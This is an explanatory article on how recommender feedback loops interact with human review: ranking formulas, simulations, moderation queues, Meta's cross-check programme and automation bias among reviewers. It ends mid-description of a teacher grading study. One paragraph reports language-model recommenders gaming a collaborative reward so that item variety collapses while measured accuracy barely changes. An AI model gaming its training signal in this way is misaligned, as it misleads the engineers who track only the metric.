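# Effects of human review and intervention on feedback loops in recommender systems

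## How a recommender feeds on its own output, and where people step in

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video on a streaming site and pick the products on a shop's front page. Nearly all of them learn from how people respond to the items the system chose to show. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations.

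People often intervene in the loop. Platforms employ reviewers to judge whether an item or account breaks the rules or deserves wider or narrower reach, which is what human review means here. Staff also make manual overrides, which are decisions that replace or alter what the ranking system would have done. An override changes what users see, so it also changes the data used for later rankings. This can help the platform, as when a harmful post stops spreading early, or hurt it, as when a mistake continues to affect rankings after it was made.

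### Building a feed

A typical feed works in six steps. The software gathers a pool of candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform for every user would take too long. It scores each candidate by how it predicts the user will respond, ranks the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. Then it logs what the user did, and engineers use the logs to retrain the scoring model.

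X, formerly Twitter, offers a rare public example of how a recommender works. It released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. According to X's notes on the May release (2026), the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere on the platform. One transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, ranks them all. A code walkthrough by the blogger codepointer, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explains that the software attaches extra data to each candidate post before scoring it, including the post's engagement statistics. If the scorer uses those statistics, past likes can affect a post's ranking without any retraining. The public code is an incomplete guide to the feed because X published only part of it, as Leibniz-HBI's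 *Code of X's Algorithm Published* cautions.

The score is often a weighted sum. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the predicted probability of each action by a weight and added up the results. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relays one reading of the weights, in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. Take two posts with made-up probabilities. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.33. Post B has a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 0.2% of a reply, so it scores about 0.22. Post A is only a third as likely to be liked, but it scores higher because it is five times as likely to get a reply, and the formula doesn't distinguish arguments from other conversations.

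The problem starts with logging. The log records clicks only on items the system showed, in the positions it chose, so items users never saw get no clicks. People also click much more on items at the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) approximates this effect by giving position *n* a weight of *n* to the power −0.8, so the tenth item gets about 16% of the weight of the first. If two equally good items appear in first and tenth place, a model trained on the clicks without accounting for position will score the first item higher, and the system will put it back on top.

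Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding, and it distorts evaluation as well as training. Engineers commonly test a new recommender on old logs held out from training. If an earlier recommender shaped those logs, the test favours new systems that resemble the old one.

### Early luck in the Music Lab

The classic evidence that small differences in visibility grow comes from an experiment that used no learning algorithm. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab where 14,341 visitors, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to see only the names of bands and songs, and the rest, in equal shares, to eight separate "worlds" where they also saw how many people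 in their own world had already downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

History happens only once, so when a song becomes a hit, no one can check whether it would have become one anyway. The eight worlds make that check possible because the same songs start over in each one, with interchangeable audiences.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download count was the only hint of a song's popularity. In the second, with 7,192 participants, the songs appeared in a single column from most to least downloaded, which is about as simple as a recommender can be. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability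 as the average difference in a song's market share between one world and another.

In both experiments, success was more unequal among songs in all eight worlds than in the group that chose without download counts, and a song's success varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs by downloads. The best songs, as judged by the people who saw no counts, seldom did badly and the worst seldom became hits, but songs in between could have almost any result.

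Two features of the design limit what it can show about ranking. No group saw the songs in order of popularity without the counts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the top position from the effect of other people's taste. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, but comparing ranked and unranked songs across the two experiments gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment, where participants were randomly assigned. Within each world of about 700 people, inequality settled at a fairly stable level instead of continuing to rise.

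### What repeated retraining does in simulations

The Music Lab experiment used one ranking rule throughout, but a deployed recommender also retrains on the results of its own recommendations. Few outsiders can observe this retraining, so researchers simulate it.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user had a fixed liking for each item and picked one item per step, weighing that liking against the item's position in the recommender's list. They compared recommenders that ranked by popularity, by content, by the choices of friends, and by matrix factorization (a method that infers tastes from patterns in who consumed what). They also included a random recommender and an ideal one with access to every user's true preferences. Each system trained once and then served 50 steps in one set of runs, and retrained at every step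 for 90 steps in the other.

The study measured homogenisation by how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose a little and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose beyond the ideal level for every system except the random one and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they consumed. The users who did worst tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. Unequal attention across items was a separate problem, since matrix factorization and content matching homogenised users about equally, but matrix factorization left consumption more concentrated on a few items.

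The simulated users are simplified and their tastes never change, so the result shows what retraining can do, but not how much it does on any real platform. Chaney and colleagues also found, in a preliminary trial, that reweighting the data to account for earlier recommendations both raised utility and reduced homogenisation. They advise platforms, at a minimum, to log what the system recommended alongside what users did, since nobody can separate the two afterwards without that record.

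Earlier studies reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders seemed to broaden what each person consumed while narrowing what users consumed as a group. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested this by running eight recommenders on real purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm, retraining them monthly for two simulated years. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing one on their own.

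The paradox appears when end points are compared across adoption rates, because individual consumption often looks more diverse at high rates. At any given adoption rate, though, individual diversity falls month after month, with every recommender and on both datasets. High adoption mostly means that the decline starts from a more diverse point. The collective effects are much less uniform. On Amazon, one recommender's collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and users' purchases grew more alike. On Last.fm, the changes were mild and similarity between users barely moved. On both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time.

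Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual diversity falls at all adoption rates, and their range includes zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from how the simulated users choose on their own, rather than from the recommender. In the model, 80% of the items a user considers are already popular with everybody or with that user.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with language models instead of formulas. About 5,000 of these agents shopped for office products and about 20,000 for toys, over 15 cycles of recommending, choosing and retraining. Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, which score items one by one, with two generative recommenders, which generate an item as a sequence of codes, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. On office products,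 the average overlap between two users' lists ended at 0.223 for one conventional system and 0.064 for the best generative one, so newer designs may homogenise less. But exposure grew more concentrated on popular items with all four systems. The largest increase was with a conventional system on toys, where the Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their agents against real shoppers and ran each configuration once, so the ordering of the systems is more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

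Training one recommender on another's scores can have a similar effect in a single pass. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) reports that after language-model recommenders were trained on such scores, the number of different items they ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837 on a dataset of beauty products and from 840 to 169 on one of sports goods. On the beauty data, the standard accuracy measure hardly changed (0.0851 before, 0.0843 after), so an engineer tracking only accuracy would have missed the drop in variety.

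Across the simulations, the most consistent finding is that attention piles up on items that are already popular. Whether users also become more alike depends on the algorithm and the domain.

The most direct evidence from a real platform comes from Facebook. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, first proved that if users drift slightly towards what a recommender already scores highly for them, a common type of recommender's estimates of their tastes keep growing more extreme indefinitely. The proof assumes this drift, so it cannot show that real users have it. The researchers then ran a live test on users whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity (permitted, but mildly problematic) over a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 people and changed nothing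 for a control group of the same size. The two groups saw about the same amount of borderline nudity at first, but the gap between them widened over three weeks. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, because fewer showings lead to fewer clicks and then to lower predictions, but the gap would also widen if the treatment reached people gradually.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose an item gets *P* extra views, whether from an intervention or another source. Some of those viewers like or share it, so the recommender ranks it higher and it gets further views in the next round. The loop gain, *g*, is the number of further views per extra view. If one view in twenty produces a like, and each like leads to ten more views, then *g* is 0.5.

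The push of *P* views brings *gP* more in the next round, then *g*²*P*, and so on. When *g* is below 1 the sum is finite:

total extra views = *P* + *gP* + *g*²*P* + … = *P* / (1 − *g*)

Here is what happens to a push of 10,000 views:

| Loop gain *g* | Total extra views in the end | Extra views after the push and four more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12,500 | 12,496 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 19,375 |
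| 0.9 | 100,000 | 40,951 |
| 0.95 | 200,000 | 45,244 |

At *g* = 1, every round adds another 10,000 views, and above 1, each round adds more than the last. Growth then stops only when the audience runs out.

The total rises steeply as *g* approaches 1. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it, but the counts after four rounds are still close together, so early counts are a poor guide to an item's final total. The formula also applies to views that are taken away. Removing 10,000 views from an item at *g* = 0.5 lowers its total by 20,000. The loop amplifies correct and mistaken demotions by the same factor.

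All these numbers are illustrative. Researchers rarely measure *g*, and it surely varies between items and audiences and drops as a post runs out of people who might care about it. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, split the wider loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what people think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link, often of small or context-dependent effects, and knew of no study that measured the closed loop on a real recommender. They also give reasons to expect the loop's effects to level off, since people have limited hours and other sources of information, and many recommenders include a step that forces some variety. The levelling-off in Music Lab and in the simulation by Barlacchi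 and colleagues fits that expectation. Runaway growth is possible for a single post in its first hours, but it is a poor default assumption for a whole platform.

### The points where people enter

An intervention can add or remove a push, or it can change the gain. People get the chance to do both at several points.

| What people do | What it changes in the loop |
|---|---|
| Choose which items to review, and in what order | Which pushes anyone checks before they grow |
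| Judge an item | Whether its spread continues; a false positive, an item judged to break the rules that does not, loses its views for nothing |
| Supply training labels, the recorded judgments from which a classifier or ranking model learns | The treatment of every similar item later on |
| Remove an item, or demote it (reduce how widely it appears without removing it) | Removal ends the item's loop; demotion cuts its views in each round |
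| Attach a warning or other notice | How viewers respond, and so what the system logs |
| Promote an item with a boost, a manual or rule-based increase in its score or number of showings | The size of the initial push |
| Put accounts on an exemption list, which spares their posts some or all ordinary enforcement | Whether anything checks those accounts' pushes |

A judgment on one post affects one feedback loop, while a training label, an exemption or a rule about copies affects thousands, most of which the person who made the decision will never see.

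These steps also affect one another. A reviewer who sees a classifier's verdict first may defer to it too readily (automation bias), and that agreement may then become a training label for the same classifier. When an editor promotes a post by hand, the resulting clicks look like ordinary popularity in the log unless someone marks them.

### The thesis that oversight can make failures worse

*Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight, usually justified as a way to catch machine errors, also brings risks, and that flawed oversight can raise the chance of a "cascade" or compound failure, in which several apparently trivial faults build into a serious one. In a cascade, a small push or error grows into a large effect because each later step repeats or enlarges it.

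In the proposed mechanism, people sometimes misjudge the quality of the data and the retrieved items. Their errors steer the system towards poorer items or false associations. The resulting recommendations look acceptable at first, so nobody intervenes, and the system keeps learning from users' responses to them.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a three-page workshop position paper with no experiment or data of its own. The paper's most striking figure, that human overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time, comes from a European Commission study of discrimination in algorithmic decision-making, not from recommenders or content moderation. Kennedy and colleagues blame those lapses mainly on people putting their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. Content reviewers, who apply set rules to a queue of items, are in a rather different position,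 so the argument has to be judged on other evidence.

The loop model is a rough guide to which review errors can cascade. If a reviewer wrongly removes one post and wrongly keeps another, both small errors fade within a few rounds when the gain *g* is low. Scattered mistakes like these do some harm, but errors cascade only if they are biased in the same direction, a later step copies them, or the gain is high.

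One of the paper's own examples does show a skew in one direction. It cites a review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which found that Meta proactively detected potentially violating Arabic content at significantly higher rates than Hebrew content. A likely reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Reviewers didn't cause this disparity and couldn't have corrected it by judging individual posts more carefully, because it came from an earlier decision about where to use automated detection.

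## Deciding what people review, and how fast

Every large platform has to decide where to look for violations, because users post far more than any staff could read. When the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the company's procedures in 2021 and 2022, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on posts. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. People can recheck only a few of them, so it matters a great deal which ones they see and how soon.

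### How posts reach reviewers

A post usually reaches a reviewer because a user reported it or because a classifier flagged it as suspicious but not clearly bad enough to remove automatically. Of the violating content that Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram, technology detects the vast majority before anyone reports it, according to the company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The balance may be changing, though. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports".

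Software then has to order the queue. Meta combines severity, virality and the likelihood that a post breaks a rule into a single ranking score. Virality is the difficult one to measure, because a review can prevent only future views.

Suppose the rate at which a post gets views halves each day. Post A went up three days ago and has 100,000 views. Post B went up an hour ago and has 2,000. Post A has had seven-eighths of the views it will get, so only about 14,000 remain. Post B has had less than 3% of its views and has about 68,000 to come. A queue sorted by views so far would send reviewers to A first, although removing B would prevent nearly five times as many views.

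Predicted reach is therefore a better guide than a view count, but it depends on a forecast. If the forecast comes from a model much like the one that ranks the feed, a post that the model underrates will also sit low in the review queue, and reviewers will get to it only after it has spread widely.

### Organised false reporting

Reporting a post takes almost no effort, so a group that wants to silence someone can report that person's posts in bulk. Even unconvincing reports can work, because each harmless post sent to review is another chance for a reviewer to remove one by mistake. If reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they see, and their errors are independent, a campaign that gets 20 of a target's harmless posts reviewed has a 64% chance of getting at least one removed. A removal can also count as a strike against the account, and on Meta's platforms repeated strikes bring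 increasingly long bans on posting. Even if an appeal succeeds, the post may be restored too late to reach most of its potential audience.

Platforms can weaken the simplest version of this tactic by merging reports, so that further complaints about a post add nothing to the first. But merging can interfere with enforcement, because Meta applies some of its bullying rules only if the target makes the report. If the system picks a bystander's report to represent the rest, the reviewer may not know that the target also complained. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to choose the report most likely to come from the target, and Meta was still working out how to do this at the end of 2025.

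Meta protects human rights defenders and political dissidents by putting them on its lists for additional review, partly because it believes that states or other adversaries may target them with mass reporting. This policy does not show how often mass-reporting campaigns succeed.

### What a delay costs

If an item's views halve every *h* days, the share of its lifetime views that have already happened after *t* days is

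1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

| Time before removal | Views halve every 6 hours | Views halve every day | Views halve every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 75% | 29% | 11% |
| 1 day | 94% | 50% | 21% |
| 5 days | over 99.9% | 97% | 69% |
| 12 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The half-lives are illustrative, and real posts don't fade this smoothly. The important feature of the curve is that most views come early, which fits Meta's statement to the Oversight Board that "most views happen when content is fresh". In the previous section's loop model, daily halving corresponds to a gain of 0.5 with one round a day. With a gain of 0.9, only 41% of the views would have happened within the first five days, so late removal still does some good for the few posts that keep spreading.

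Removing an item doesn't undo the views it already received or delete copies that people saved and posted elsewhere. Its clicks also stay in the recommender's logs unless engineers take them out before the next retraining.

Even a small shortfall in review capacity can cause long delays, because the queue grows whenever items arrive faster than people review them. If 1,000 items arrive each day and staff review 900, 3,000 items are waiting after 30 days. If reviewers take the oldest first, a new item then waits 3,000 / 900 = 3.3 days. If an item gets half as many views each day as the day before, it will have had 90% of its views by the time someone reviews it.

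A backlog also persists after the platform hires enough people to keep up with new items. At 1,000 reviews a day, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink, and each new item still waits three days. Clearing it within another month would take 1,100 reviews a day. False reporting can also create a backlog. If a team is just keeping up with 900 items a day and a campaign adds 100 false reports a day, the team falls behind by 100 items a day.

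Reordering the queue doesn't shorten it, but it changes which items wait. If 200 of each day's 1,000 items are severe and reviewers take those first, they can finish them the same day. That leaves 700 reviews a day for the other 800 items, so after a month a new one waits about 4.3 days. This trade-off is sensible as long as the software judges severity correctly. A severe post that it mistakes for a mild one waits longer than it would in a first-come, first-served queue.

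### Measured delays and simulated takedowns

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long illegal posts stay online and then simulates how the delay affects their spread. The delays come from a public database in which platforms record their moderation decisions under the European Union's Digital Services Act. For posts that platforms classified as illegal in 2024, the average time from posting to removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

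These figures are not a sound basis for ranking review teams. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and the average for hate speech on YouTube was 12 days. Platforms label more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own terms rather than of the law, so the sample leaves out nearly all ordinary moderation.

The delay that matters for review queues starts when a post goes up, not when the platform is notified. Platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after notification, but Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or flags the post, and faster reviewers can't shorten that part.

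The researchers simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts built from Twitter follower data. The simulated users posted new messages or reshared ones from their feeds, favouring those that were appealing, recent and popular. At every step, each illegal message had a fixed chance of removal, which deleted it from all feeds at once. The researchers varied that chance so that removal took, on average, from two hours to about two years, and compared the results with runs without removals.

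With average delays below nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95% to 100% on every measure. With an average delay of a day, it cut both the number of times users saw illegal posts and the number of users who saw any by only about 60%. With delays beyond roughly 46 days, removal had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

If views halve daily and removal times vary as they do in this simulation, with an average of *D* days, removal prevents 1 / (1 + 0.69*D*) of the views. That is 59% for one day, 19% for six days and 4% for 31. The one-day figure is similar to the simulation's, but partly by luck, since the simulated posts don't follow a halving rule. For nine hours the formula gives only 79%, probably because it assumes views peak as soon as a post appears, while a simulated post takes time to spread from follower to follower.

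The simulation leaves out posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. Many feeds now include these, which could make a post spread much faster. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than others. If they are more appealing, delays do more harm than the results suggest. The general finding that delay makes moderation less effective is less doubtful, because earlier research that Truong and colleagues cite, including Schneider and Rizoiu's *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), also found this.

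This doesn't mean that platforms should remove everything within the hour. Germany, Austria and France passed laws requiring platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. Critics objected that short deadlines backed by fines encourage companies to delete anything doubtful, and France's Constitutional Council struck down the French law over freedom of expression. For cases that need more thought, Truong and colleagues suggest reducing a post's visibility while reviewers decide.

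### Meta's cross-check programme

Cross-check makes the opposite trade-off, delaying enforcement to avoid false positives. Meta started the system in 2013, but it drew wide attention only in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board asked Meta 74 questions, and Meta fully answered 58. Meta also refused to provide the list of protected accounts, citing privacy law, and supplied limited aggregate data almost five months after the first request.

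In October 2021, the list had about 660,000 entries by Meta's count, covering users and other entities such as pages and groups. They included politicians, journalists, celebrities, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name. Commercial interests shaped the selection, and one factor was how senior an executive would have to get involved if Meta made a mistake. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts that went through this review but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

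When Meta's systems flag an ordinary user's post as a violation, the company normally removes it or covers it with a warning. A flagged post from a listed account stayed up instead, and people could go on liking and sharing it through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a first reviewer decides that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and market looks at it again.
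3. A specialist group called the Early Response Team reviews it and, for the first time, can order its removal.
4. In difficult cases, that team consults policy experts and the public policy, communications and legal departments.
5. In rare cases, senior leadership decides.

If reviewers at any stage found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. If the regional team found a violation, the post only moved on to the next stage. This protects posts that follow the rules well, but each extra review is another chance to mistakenly clear a post that breaks them. Suppose that every reviewer after the first is wrong 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. With two further reviews, a post that follows the rules comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A rule-breaking post stays up if either is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. With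 all four further reviews, the chance that a rule-breaking post stays up rises to 34%. In its own research, Meta attributed the extra views that violating posts received under cross-check to both mistaken clearances and delay.

Meta added a second track, General Secondary Review, in 2021 and opened it to all users in early 2022. An algorithm picks out flagged posts for another look, whoever wrote them, based on how sensitive the topic and the account are, how severe the penalty would be, how likely a false positive is, and how many people the post will probably reach. But the regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision.

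Meta separately used exemptions it called "technical corrections", each of which blocked enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account. They applied about a thousand times a day, mainly to rules on spam and impersonation. Meta admitted that teams had sometimes unintentionally given one account several corrections, which let it escape many kinds of enforcement.

### How long posts waited

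The regional teams had a target of 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but Meta told the Oversight Board that the mean time to a final decision for listed accounts was more than five days. The mean was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait in the data was 222 days.

If a post's daily views halve each day, a post removed after five days has already had 97% of its views, and one removed after 12 days has had practically all of them. Removal that late still matters for penalties and for anyone who finds the post later, but it has almost no effect on reach. The five- and 12-day figures are averages, which a few waits of several months can raise considerably, so many decisions may have been much quicker. The Board asked Meta to publish medians as well.

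Meta said in its defence that the posts that waited longest were ones it had classed as low severity. As in the queue example, it is sensible to let spam wait while reviewers deal with hate speech. But that doesn't explain the best-known failure, which Meta blamed on a backlog. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. According to the *Guardian*, the video stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review found that people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it.

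Neymar's account had more than 100 million followers, and the violation was clear and serious, so any working priority system should have put the post near the front of the review queue. Meta later confirmed that it only removed the post, although the normal penalty would have been to disable the account. One case can't show how often this happened, but it does show that a short delay is enough for a post to reach many people when the initial audience is huge.

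### The case for a second look

Meta's best argument for cross-check is the overturn rate, the share of re-reviewed decisions that the later review reverses. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods in the year before the opinion. For posts that the algorithm chose, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. Without the second review of those posts, Meta would have taken down a lot of legitimate speech.

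Still, cross-check's effect differs greatly between reversal rates of 30% and 90%. Out of 1,000 flagged posts from listed accounts, a 90% rate means cross-check protects 900 innocent posts and leaves 100 rule-breaking ones up during review. At 30%, it protects 300 and leaves up 700. These figures assume that the final decisions are right, and Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether they were. In some reversals, both decisions may be correct under the rules each reviewer had, because the Early Response Team can apply exceptions, such as one for newsworthy posts, that ordinary reviewers can't use.

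The case for guaranteeing review is stronger for the track open to everybody, where the overturn rate was consistently high. Yet Meta guaranteed review to the listed accounts and gave the other track whatever capacity was left. The Board concluded that many of the posts that timed out were probably legitimate. Their overturn rate may have been somewhat lower than the 70% for reviewed posts, since the algorithm ranks posts partly by the chance of a false positive, but it is unlikely to have been close to zero. Because it had too few reviewers, Meta therefore left rule-breaking posts from famous accounts online and also took down innocent posts from everyone else.

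### What the Board asked for, and what changed

The Board made 32 recommendations to Meta. The most important for feedback loops was to hide or remove high-severity posts during the extra review, with a notice in their place, so that they don't collect views. For milder cases, the Board suggested options such as downranking. It also recommended that Meta hire enough reviewers to avoid a backlog, handle human rights cases separately from business partners, and publish how many views rule-breaking posts gain during the delay.

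It makes sense for Meta to hide only severe posts during review, because hiding a legitimate post also removes it during the hours when it would get the most attention. At an 80% overturn rate, hiding every post under review would suppress four legitimate posts for each bad one. That risk is justified for intimate images or credible threats, which can do great harm in a few more hours online, but usually not for suspected spam from a news publisher.

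In March 2023, Meta updated *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, a post by its president of global affairs (Clegg, 2021), to say that it would carry out 11 of the Board's recommendations in full and 15 in part. It declined five and was still assessing one. Meta said it was fully implementing the advice on severe posts, and that it already removed some "extremely high severity content" during review and reduced the visibility of some other potential harms. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding three months earlier that flagged posts remained fully accessible. Meta didn't say when the practice had begun or how many posts it covered.

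The company also agreed to set time targets for reviews and to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It said it would explore a time-out for their posts when volumes surged, similar to the one already applied to ordinary users' posts. But it refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained while awaiting review, which would be the most direct measure of the harm caused by the delay.

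Meta did some of this. The Oversight Board later reported that the company had cleared the outstanding backlogs for listed users and cut its enforcement exemption list by more than half. But towards the end of 2024, Meta began to extend cross-check and similar schemes to more users. It also moved its regional staff to the final layer of review, so they no longer had time to look regularly for people who should be on the list. In March 2025 the cross-check team asked the Board how to widen coverage further. According to the *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the outcome included more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority decision, so a single reviewer can't clear a post as one could in the old chain for listed accounts.

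Cross-check was still running in 2026. The progress report that accompanied Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the situation at the end of 2025, three years after the opinion. By then, Meta had built systems to record how well its mistake-prevention programmes performed and was checking the data. It planned to develop a measure of how long violating posts spend at each stage of review, and to tell the Board in the second half of 2026 how it would publish the main results. It was still deciding whether to separate human rights cases from business ones. It had not published current waiting times or overturn rates, so the 2022 figures remain the best available, and outsiders can't tell whether the five-day average has fallen.

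## Reviewing what a machine has already judged

A classifier has usually judged a flagged post before a reviewer opens it. The reviewer's screen may show a score, a suggested verdict or the rule that the post supposedly breaks. Extra reviews, like those in cross-check, protect users only if reviewers notice when the classifier's verdict is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for instance by removing a harmless post because the classifier flagged it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. A reviewer might check the ten seconds of a video that the software highlighted and miss a threat that appears a minute later.

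People can also distrust machines too much. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice when following it would lead to better decisions. Both faults matter, because a reviewer can spoil correct verdicts as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets a share *e* of its verdicts wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and reverses a share *r* of the right ones. Review lowers the total number of errors only if

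*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Here is what four imaginary reviewers do with 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Usually defers | 30% | 1% | 79 |
| Careful | 70% | 3% | 57 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 12% | 118 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most machine errors but introduces even more by overturning correct verdicts, which outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

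### Why busy reviewers tend to agree

Contract moderators typically review hundreds of items a day and decide each one in seconds, under complicated rules that often change. Suppose accepting the classifier's verdict takes 20 seconds and one click, while rejecting it takes 60 seconds because the reviewer has to pick a different rule and write a reason. A reviewer who rejects 10% of verdicts then averages 24 seconds per item, while one who rejects 30% averages 32 seconds and gets through a quarter fewer items in the same time. If managers set targets for speed, the second reviewer looks slow, whether or not the rejections were right.

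Accuracy targets don't necessarily help. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who accepts all its labels without reading the posts will also score 95%.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that searching through images, video or text can tire people until they look only at what the AI has highlighted, which leads to errors of omission. They also found that people rely on AI more when a task involves more information, and when a case is neither clearly serious nor clearly trivial.

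### Experiments with planted mistakes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept an AI's suggestions more often when rejecting them takes extra effort. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the mistakes. Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and half could win a bonus for accuracy.

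Having to type corrections led participants to make fewer of them. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for who the participants were. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

An accuracy of 66% or 68% is modest, since a participant who rejected all seven suggestions would have scored 57%. Participants caught most of the simple mistakes (82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column), but only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the definitions they had to apply. Applying content rules also requires understanding definitions, so the 31% figure is the most worrying one for moderation.

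Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative views were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values. This is a correlation, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways.

The kind of error that remains also matters. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who checked a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch, whose errors were more random. A classifier tends to be wrong about the same kinds of posts, and such systematic errors are more likely to cascade. The suspicious reviewer in the table leaves more errors than the deferential one, but the deferential reviewer's errors are more likely to follow a pattern, which later models can then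 learn.

A second review also helps less when reviewers make the same mistakes. The cross-check example assumed that reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every reviewer accepts the classifier's wrong verdict on 6% of posts, and their remaining errors are independent. Two reviewers will then both be wrong on about 6% of posts instead of 1%, and adding a third will hardly help.

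An experiment with Greek teachers tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a colleague. As Dolan reported in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested grade of five out of ten. Some teachers received work that deserved an eight and others received work that deserved a two, so the suggested grade was always wrong. The researchers randomly labelled the grade as coming from an AI or a human colleague, and measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

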